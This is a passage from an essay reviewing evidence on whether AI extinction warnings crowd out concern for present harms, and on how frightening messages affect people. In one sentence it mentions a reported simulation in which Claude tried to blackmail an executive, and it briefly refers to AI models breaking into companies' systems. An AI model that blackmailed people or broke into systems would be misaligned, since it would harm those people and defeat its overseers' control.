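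The compromise proposals also have to be pursued honestly. The common-ground statement does this by setting out the disagreements between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor alongside the agreed points. A campaigner who talks to a legislator only about deepfakes, while hoping for a law that will stop superintelligence, is being dishonest. If the legislator finds out, he will have good reason to believe the next person who tells him that AI safety is a front for something else.

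### When criticising the description is a way to dismiss the danger

Other people suspect that talk about framing is a polite way to avoid discussing the danger itself. A critic can object to metaphors for years without saying whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. Price suspected this of the *Nature* editorial, and wrote to the journal about it with Matthew Connolly before he developed his own argument. Even if current risks are as serious as the editors thought, that is no evidence that future risks are small.

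One way to tell whether a critic of the warnings takes the danger seriously is to ask what they would want done if everyone described it perfectly. Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for naming AI as the largest existential risk of the century and then recommending research on how to build it safely, instead of considering a moratorium or asking the public. In 2021, most of the people they were criticising would not have suggested anything so drastic.

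Pinker, who separates AI safety from AI doom, also has an answer in his list of safeguards. But he calls most extinction scenarios preposterous, so he is disputing the danger itself as well as how it is described, and readers should judge his argument on the evidence about the danger. *Nature*'s editors wanted regulators to deal with the harm AI was already doing, but their only advice about extinction, given in the headline, was to stop talking about it.

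## Whether extinction warnings crowd out concern for present harms

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors claimed that extinction warnings distract from the present harms of AI, as did Gebru, Bender and their co-authors. Neither group measured whether this was happening. Defenders of the warnings answered that people can worry about both at once, but hardly any of them had tested that.

Calling extinction warnings a "distraction" implies that they draw attention away from present harms and that those harms deserve it more. Evidence about attention can test only the first claim. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is about right, an editor who drops a story on biased hiring software to report the estimate has chosen well. If the danger is negligible, time spent reading about it is wasted even if it would not otherwise have gone to present harms. People who disagree about the danger will therefore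 disagree about whether to regret a shift in attention, but they could still agree on whether one happened.

### Four routes to distraction

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the distraction claim into a formal argument, which they pieced together from the *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and press reports of what Gebru and others had said. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

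- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate discussions of AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

A further premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

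Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT may explain this more simply than extinction warnings do, because it excited investors and alarmed everybody else at the same time. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

They accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but point out that tobacco and energy executives were too, and usually played risks down. They grant that executives who lobby for self-regulation might well distract from present harms, but think that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulation.

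Some researchers find little evidence that companies steer debate towards future risks. For example, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. A company that kept talking about future catastrophe would also risk more regulation now.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.

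Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported". They concede that talk of existential risk could cause "some" distraction, because existential risk and present harms sometimes call for different work. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from the training data, which someone worried about superintelligence may consider useless.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the paper's argument carefully, and parts of it are weak. The paper states that there is no evidence that the warnings increased investment, but few people had looked for any. One apology from Google is little evidence of what AI companies usually talk about. Newsom vetoed the bill, but legislators had already spent time debating and passing it.

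The four effects are also somewhat beside the point, because the distraction claim in its simplest form is that attention is limited, so more for one subject leaves less for another. That version doesn't involve executives or investors. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always zero-sum, meaning that one subject can gain attention without another losing it. This is true in general, but it doesn't show whether extinction warnings drew attention away from present harms.

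### What headlines do to worry

The best evidence on individual worry comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance, so they couldn't choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

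The researchers divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third five about benefits, and a control group read none. All the headlines came from real news stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

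Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions were whether AI could cause each outcome ("capability"), how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate the immediate risks lower.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
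|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
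| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few would look convincing by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven results for present harms also rose, though only one of those increases remained significant after the adjustment. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction became more inclined to think that AI could cause ordinary harm as well, the opposite of what would happen if the warnings distracted them from it. A frightening story about a technology may make people trust it less in general.

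The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall is plausible, because a deepfake may look like a smaller problem to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. When the researchers asked again in the third experiment, the rating rose slightly. The unadjusted p-value for that result, 0.45, implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The third experiment therefore makes a large fall unlikely, but the two experiments together do not rule out a small one.

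In the third experiment, participants in all four groups thought present harms more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two as about equal. This is odd, because extinction, taken literally, would include the loss of every job and so must have the greater impact. Perhaps people rated job losses so near the top of the scale that they had no room to go higher, or perhaps they didn't picture everyone dying. Either way, the impact ratings are a crude measure of what people think matters most.

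#### What the experiments leave out

Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas critics are complaining about years of coverage. The experiments also took place two years before Coxon's thread, before AI models had broken into real companies' systems, and people might react differently now.

A more serious problem is that participants can give every danger a nine without having to choose among them, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for debate. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people in the earlier experiments to rank outcomes and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to a real choice, but their main conclusion rests on the ratings.

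Their title is therefore a little stronger than their results justify. In the text, they write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes describes the findings better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Arvind Narayanan, who had once accepted the distraction argument, responded to the article by saying publicly that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier for a different reason, after seeing AI safety and AI ethics campaigners benefit from each other's policy work even though they mostly refused to cooperate. He also pointed out that the experiments were about individual opinions, and that the groups that influence policy could be distracted without public opinion changing.

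### Whether speculation narrows the imagination

Some critics worry instead that imagined futures make people worse at noticing ordinary harm. An experiment on health technology suggests that the effect depends on what people imagine. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of AI health tools, such as an app that monitors stress. One group started immediately. Another group began by reading short invented stories in which such a tool helped or hurt someone. A third discussed the stories with simulated experts before starting.

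The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. Damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and invasion of privacy accounted for 79 percent of the answers in the group without stories. People who had discussed the stories gave much more varied answers, and only they mentioned cultural harms, political harms and violence that technology makes easier.

Zhao and colleagues measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each type of harm. Entropy is zero if everyone names the same type, and about 4.09 if the answers fall equally into all 17. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories alone, and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Answers divided equally among 2^H types would have the same entropy, which works out to about 5 types for the first group, nearly 8 for the second and 13 for the third.

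So speculation can help people notice present or near-future harms. But these stories were about patients, nurses and phone apps, not extinction. The third group also had a whole discussion to think of more answers. Most participants had a technical background, and the two people who sorted the answers by type agreed only moderately. The experiment is a good reply to general objections to speculation. A fair test of extinction stories would use a story about a superintelligence instead of a phone app and count how many people still mentioned privacy.

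### What can run out

A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about anything else. News space, grants, working hours and parliamentary time are harder to expand, and critics who speak of distraction usually mean competition for these.

Changes in a newspaper's coverage of AI don't by themselves show what effect extinction warnings had, because that depends on what the newspaper would have printed without them. Suppose it runs ten stories about AI in a month, eight on present harms and two on extinction. In the same month a year later, it runs twenty, twelve on present harms and eight on extinction. A critic of the warnings can correctly say that the share of stories on present harms has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, and a defender that the number of such stories has risen by half.

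A news outlet might run six extra stories on extinction and twelve on present harms. If it would otherwise have run fifteen stories on present harms, the extra extinction stories displaced three, a crowding-out rate of one half. If it would otherwise have run only ten, the warnings led to two more stories on present harms, and the rate is negative. Almost all the available data are totals and shares, with no good estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

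#### Searches and news

Swoboda and colleagues say that interest in present harms has held up, relying mainly on a late-2023 online analysis of attention trends. Its author works in AI governance and feels closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who work on present harms. He compared Google searches, follower counts on X, grants and new policies in the months before and after the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared.

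Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after that spring, and critics such as Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster. But ChatGPT had made the whole subject popular, so concern about extinction and concern about present harms could both have grown even if the first was holding back the second.

The author tried to account for this by including general interest in AI in a statistical model. In the model, when searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

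The model works only if nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely. People who watched a single television interview could look up both extinction and Bender that evening. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI. The author called the evidence weak. It counts against a collapse of interest in present harms, but it could easily miss a modest decline.

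News coverage can at least show whether extinction dominates. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI and to classify the effects. An article could count in several categories:

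| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. These figures are evidence against the claim that extinction has taken over the news. People who care mainly about the environment have a stronger complaint, though nothing shows that stories about extinction displaced stories about power stations.

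The count gives a paragraph on an inside page the same weight as a front-page story, and extinction may get more than its share of front-page stories. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so some prominent newspapers may be missing. When they checked 1,060 of the model's classifications by hand, about 15 percent were plainly wrong. They also added up nearly three years of coverage, so the totals don't show any change after May 2023.

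*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a narrower study, examined opinion pieces and other argumentative texts in Sweden and found that long-term risk was "not very present". It also found that academics led the debate more than politicians did. Both results predate Coxon's thread, which may have brought an extinction warning to more people in two days than any earlier newspaper article had.

#### Money

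In the few cases on record, organisations working on the present harms of AI received larger grants after the spring of 2023, which counts against the claim that existential-risk advocacy was taking money from such work. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

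These are a handful of grants from foundations that already cared about the subject. Foundations also decide slowly, so a shift in their priorities might not have appeared until 2024 or later. If nobody had talked about extinction, the grants might have been larger, or they might have been smaller if the alarm that spring got the foundations interested.

Donors don't all have a fixed sum set aside for AI. A donor close to effective altruism who gave up on AI safety would probably put the money into malaria nets or animal welfare. Money for preventing extinction may therefore come from other causes like these, not from research on biased software. But when a government research agency has a fixed budget for "AI risk", a grant for one kind of research can use up the money for the other.

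#### Expert time

Researchers have limited time, so crowding out could plausibly show up in what they choose to study. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched more than 100,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on the safety or ethics of AI. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as mixed.

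The two fields were almost the same size, which makes it hard to argue that one has displaced the other. But "safety" here includes a lot of work on making ordinary systems reliable, so the amount of research on extinction must be smaller than the safety total. The totals also don't show how many graduate students would have joined one field if the other had been less fashionable.

Roytburg and Miller also found that 83 percent of co-authorships stayed within one camp. They suspect that the distraction argument helps keep the camps apart, but they don't try to settle whether it is true. If few researchers move between the fields, neither field can be taking many established researchers from the other. But their data also suggest that the division is less complete, since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had published work that touched on both subjects.

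#### Summits and laws

The critics' best evidence comes from politics. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that two prominent international efforts in 2023, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, overemphasized catastrophe and drew attention away from pressing social problems. They reviewed 167 papers on the actual and potential harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage.

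The review shows that governments had plenty to discuss, but not that they would have discussed it if nobody had mentioned extinction. The summit's programme is better evidence. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Ministers were there for two days, so spending time on one subject left less for the others.

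The British government said that existing international and national processes could deal with present harms better. Swoboda and colleagues defend leaving the harms to those processes by arguing that nobody expects a climate summit to spend its time on local air pollution. That is reasonable as long as the other processes address the harms. But discriminatory AI systems, unlike local air pollution, cross borders, and a process usually achieves more when prime ministers attend.

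Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) go further in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They write that the "narrative of catastrophic AI" is creating political lock-in, in which early decisions make it hard to change course later. They give several examples. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later the Commission put Yoshua Bengio in charge of a group working on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

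These examples show that people who warn of extinction have had influence. Lock-in would require more, such as a law that officials can't easily repeal or a budget they can't redirect. The European Union later passed its AI Act, much of which deals with present uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and the California bill never became law.

Bareis and colleagues also say that existential risk moved to the centre of American policy because of Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump and the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to the vice president. By the autumn of 2026 this claim looked mistaken, because Trump was calling the risks a hoax and Andreessen's firm was helping to fund a campaign against strict AI rules.

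American policy from the period mostly doesn't fit the distraction claim. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued the same year as the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more exotic dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Few became law, but Congress hasn't passed a law on extinction risk either.

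Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, count one state law on AI in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. They compared the risks discussed in reports from the 18 state committees that had published their findings on AI with those in the research literature. The committees emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks, which they often discussed only briefly. They also tended to treat each risk in isolation, while researchers stress that AI's risks come from the society around a system as well as from the technology.

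In these reports, enthusiasm for AI seems more likely than warnings of extinction to be crowding out concern for present harms. A clearer example is the Trump administration's proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which could have stopped states from acting on biased software or deepfakes. Migineishvili and colleagues report that Congress rejected it. The administration argued that rules hold back innovation, and a legislator could have found that persuasive without being distracted by extinction warnings.

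### Better tests

Someone could repeat the Zurich experiments with a fixed budget. Participants would divide $100, or ten hours of a legislator's time, among extinction, deepfakes, lost jobs and causes unrelated to AI, such as hospitals, instead of rating each danger. If people who had read about extinction took the money for it from hospitals, the warnings would be crowding out causes unrelated to AI rather than the present harms that AI's critics worry about.

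Coxon's thread offers a way to test whether extinction warnings crowd out news coverage of present harms. As far as anyone knows, he didn't choose the date of his resignation because of events involving deepfakes or hiring software. Researchers could count stories on those subjects in the same newspapers for several weeks before and after 8 September 2026, and compare the counts with those from newspapers in countries where the thread got little coverage. They would also need to record where each story appeared and how long it was.

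The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found in 2007 that the United States was less likely to send relief to victims of a natural disaster if it happened during the Olympic Games or when other big stories filled the news. So one subject can crowd out another in the news and change what a government does. Nobody has shown whether warnings of extinction have this effect on news coverage of biased software and on what governments do about it.

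In politics, useful records include witness lists, committee timetables and the bills that sponsors drop. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) classifies everyone who testified at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. To test the claim that talk of extinction helps executives dominate, someone would have to extend the list to hearings from before 2023 and compare hearings about catastrophe with hearings about privacy or jobs, because executives might make up most of the witnesses whatever the subject.

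To test whether extinction warnings draw funding away from present harms, researchers would need to see the applications that foundations rejected as well as the grants they made. If a foundation turned down a project on surveillance and spent the same budget on one about superintelligence, that would be a clear case of crowding out. One such case would be stronger evidence than another year of rising grant totals, and foundations could look for it in their own files.

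## What frightening messages do to those who hear them

Pinker thinks predictions of doom make people give up, while Torres thinks they can spur people to act. Both could be right about different people or different warnings. Researchers have since tested what people believe, say and do after reading something frightening, and the results depend heavily on which of the three they measured.

### The survey behind the claim of fatalism

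Pinker's evidence for fatalism came from *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015), which surveyed 2,073 adults in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in early 2013. Of these, 54 percent thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that our way of life would end within 100 years, and 24 percent thought the same of humans being wiped out. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each of six statements about the future, grouped by how likely they thought these two outcomes were.

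| Statement (shortened) | Way of life ends: under 50% | Way of life ends: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |
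| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 31 | 39 | 31 | 47 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

Pinker's "majority" is the 52 percent in the first row. He reported it correctly, but left out that 42 percent of the less worried people agreed with the same statement and that 79 percent of the worried group wanted to transform our way of life to create a better future. People could agree with as many statements as they liked, so at least 31 percent of the worried group (52 plus 79, minus 100) must have wanted both to look after their families and to change the world.

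*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the line Pinker used to introduce the survey: "Eat, drink, and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" The survey statement closest to that line is about enjoying life now. People who expected our way of life to end were slightly less likely than others to agree with it. Those who expected extinction were somewhat more likely to, which gives Pinker some support.

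The widest gap was on the statement about a final conflict between good and evil. People who thought extinction at least as likely as not were twice as likely as others to agree with it. Fear of extinction may make people see the world as a battlefield. But people whose religion teaches that a last battle is coming already have a reason to expect the end, regardless of what scientists or campaigners say.

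Pinker's preferred statement has a similar problem. It begins by saying that the world's future looks grim, so anyone who expects a catastrophe already agrees with half of it. A third factor could also produce both answers. For example, a person who has just lost a job may feel gloomy about the world and have little energy for anyone outside the family. Most importantly, Randle and Eckersley didn't ask which warnings people had heard, so their data can't show whether warnings made people expect a catastrophe, let alone whether that expectation made them give up.

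Randle and Eckersley also measured stress with a standard questionnaire. Stress had a correlation of 0.15 with expecting extinction, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in stress that expecting extinction accounts for, about 2 percent. Concern about personal matters such as health, money and loneliness had a correlation of 0.455, or about 21 percent of the variation. Even if expecting extinction caused all of the stress associated with it, it would explain little of why some people were more stressed than others.

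### An hour of reading about AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to frightening material. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science, and 97 of them read a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

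Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues expressed the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For AI's effect on society, the results were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing, they were about 37 times more probable. These Bayes factors don't measure how large the changes were.

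There was moderate evidence that readers did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers, or about how much blame users and developers deserve when AI causes harm. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, one of the packet's main subjects.

The analysis compared the same people before and after reading, without a control group. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain part of the shift in answers. The result for society is more reliable because the question was identical both times, though after three alarming articles some participants may have guessed what answer the researchers expected. The study did not measure what readers did afterward.

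The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of language models or of the systems that recommend films and products. Some versions described the software in human terms, such as how models "think", and others gave the same facts without such language. The wording made little or no difference to participants' opinions, including those about developers' responsibility. This is some evidence against Ball's worry that phrases like "gone rogue" help companies avoid responsibility, but it is indirect because none of these participants read about a real accident.

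Experts were harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four readings. Three warned about advanced technology, including a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference between groups. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

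#### Fear compared with hope

A master's student at Oxford compared fear with hope more directly, in an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a dissertation. One group read an article that focused on the dangers of AI, a second read about the same dangers and promising efforts to reduce them, and a third read a mixture that moved from fear to hope. A control group read no article.

The frightening article raised perceived danger the most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk from AI the highest possible rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was also highest among its readers. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the frightening or hopeful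 article were more likely than the control group to say they would read more about the subject or talk about it.

This is the opposite of paralysis, at least in people's intentions. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset its effect. The student wrote only one article for each tone, so something other than the emotion may explain the differences, and she warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

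### Near and distant dangers

People who campaign about AI want to know which warning would get someone to sign a petition. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act.

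Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The abstract calls it the worst theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates how uniform the results were.

Two of the team's four members work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, one for the communications agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to audits, testing and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They therefore had no obvious wish to find that extinction warnings fail, but the result benefits people who sell advice on better messages.

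Participants had to choose between messages, so the results show only which ones did better than others. One theme would have ranked first and another last whether all 18 messages or none of them would have moved people to act. The test did not involve signing a petition or calling a politician.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about their own death. They admit they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI, and their other results don't fit it well. Messages about children did well, which they attribute partly to news about teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, yet few subjects remind a parent of death more painfully. The results better fit their other suggestion, that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives.

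If distance is the problem, a campaigner might try to make extinction feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this with two less drastic dangers, using an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives. In one experiment, some of the 1,007 participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training funding. In another, some of the 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day.

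Participants who wrote their own story felt the danger was closer than those who read an expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The effects on policy opinions differed much more, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. This may be partly because the second experiment asked more detailed questions about policy. Still, two dangers can come to feel closer by similar amounts without changing policy opinions equally. Jonas thought people had a duty to imagine distant catastrophes and be moved by them. These experiments suggest that people can do so and still not want the policy favored by the person warning them.

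### Fear in public health

Researchers have studied fear in health campaigns for much longer. Tannenbaum, Albarracín and colleagues (2015) conducted a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each study, one group received a message designed to frighten them and another received a less frightening message or none.

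Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The average person who received such a message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group, a figure that would be 50 percent if the messages had no effect. The gain is small but useful for a health campaign that reaches millions. Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfired.

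Other researchers disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which opponents argue that fear makes people defensive and works only in rare cases. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an experiment in which the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues showed parents pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination. The pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. One such result doesn't overturn an average from 248 samples, but it does show that finding "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire doesn't guarantee that a particular message is harmless.

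Intentions are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only study that measured behaviour compared two flipcharts about tetanus, one of them frightening, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

The health evidence applies only partly to extinction warnings. Fear works better when the message includes something people can do to protect themselves, and when they need to do it only once. A smoker can book a lung scan, and a parent can have a child vaccinated. Coxon's readers could share the thread or write to a politician, but nothing they could do alone would make them much safer. An extinction warning that gives readers nothing to do lacks one of the features that make health warnings effective. The Oxford student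 similarly found that people who thought AI regulation would work were more likely to support it, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear.

### Fear and the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can prevent it and the worst effects are still to come. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was to provoke negative emotions about it. A control group read a literary passage.

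The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. They also gave participants the tedious task of searching pages of numbers for certain combinations, and paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed, up to eight.

Negative emotion increased willingness to share more than any of the other 10 methods, by 12.1 percent (likely range 9.8 to 14.6). But people in that group appeared to complete fewer pages of the tree task than the control group. Negative emotion also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was weak or moderate. These people were a minority, since belief averaged about 86 out of 100, but they are presumably the ones a campaigner most needs to persuade.

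Vlasceanu and colleagues point out that the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, which may explain the reduction. Someone who has already spent extra time on a survey may not want to stay and search for numbers, so the results may not show that gloom makes people post instead of act. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation also reduced tree planting, although it raised support for climate policies more than any other method. When the researchers adjusted for time, five methods increased tree planting, but negative emotion was not one of them, and some methods still reduced it.

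There is no good evidence here that fear paralyses people, but also no sign that it gets them to do tiresome work. Fear was most effective at getting people to share facts, which takes a few seconds. This may help explain how Coxon's thread reached so many people. It also means that a hundred million views would be a poor measure of how many people did anything else because of the thread.

Campaigners can use emotions other than fear. Despite the failure on trees, some methods do get people to act, according to a later comparison of many methods, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. Telling people the size of their carbon footprint was not among them, though governments and environmental groups often recommend it.

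### Violence and despair

Some critics make the more serious charge that telling people everyone is about to die will drive someone to violence. They reason that if a few engineers were about to kill eight billion people, many people would think force was justified to stop them. Almost everyone who warns about AI rejects that conclusion, but they can't control who reads their warnings.

None of the experiments above measured violence, and even a very large experiment could easily miss a rare violent response. Suppose researchers showed a warning to 60,000 people, about as many as took part in the whole climate study, and none of them became violent. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit for the true rate would be 3 divided by the number of people, or 1 in 20,000. Among 100 million readers, that rate would mean 5,000 violent people. The real number is surely far lower, but the experiment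 couldn't rule out 5,000.

Individual cases have the opposite weakness, because they show that violence happened but rarely what caused it. Critics have pointed to the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the Rationalist movement. In January 2025 a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont with two people linked to the group. Its members had worried about AI destroying humanity, and some reports called them a doomsday cult. They also held militant views on animal rights and unusual theories about the mind, and had been in a violent dispute with a landlord. None of this shows that fear of AI led to the shooting, and many people share that fear without hurting anyone.

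The same caution would apply to an attacker who left a note about extinction. The note would be good evidence of what he believed when he attacked, but it wouldn't show whether he would have stayed at home or found another cause if he had never read a warning. Investigators could learn more by finding out when he first read about AI, whether he was already violent by then, and whether anything he read named a target or recommended force. Researchers could also check whether threats against AI companies rise after widely read warnings, compared with threats against other prominent companies in the same weeks.

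The content of a warning probably matters too. "These people are murdering your children" gives an angry reader someone to attack, while "this technology could kill us" only describes a danger. Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes concerned governments enforcing an agreement, but a careless reader could mistake it for a call to private violence. People who believe the danger is real needn't keep quiet because a stranger might misuse their warning, but they can say plainly that violence is wrong and explain what people can lawfully do instead.

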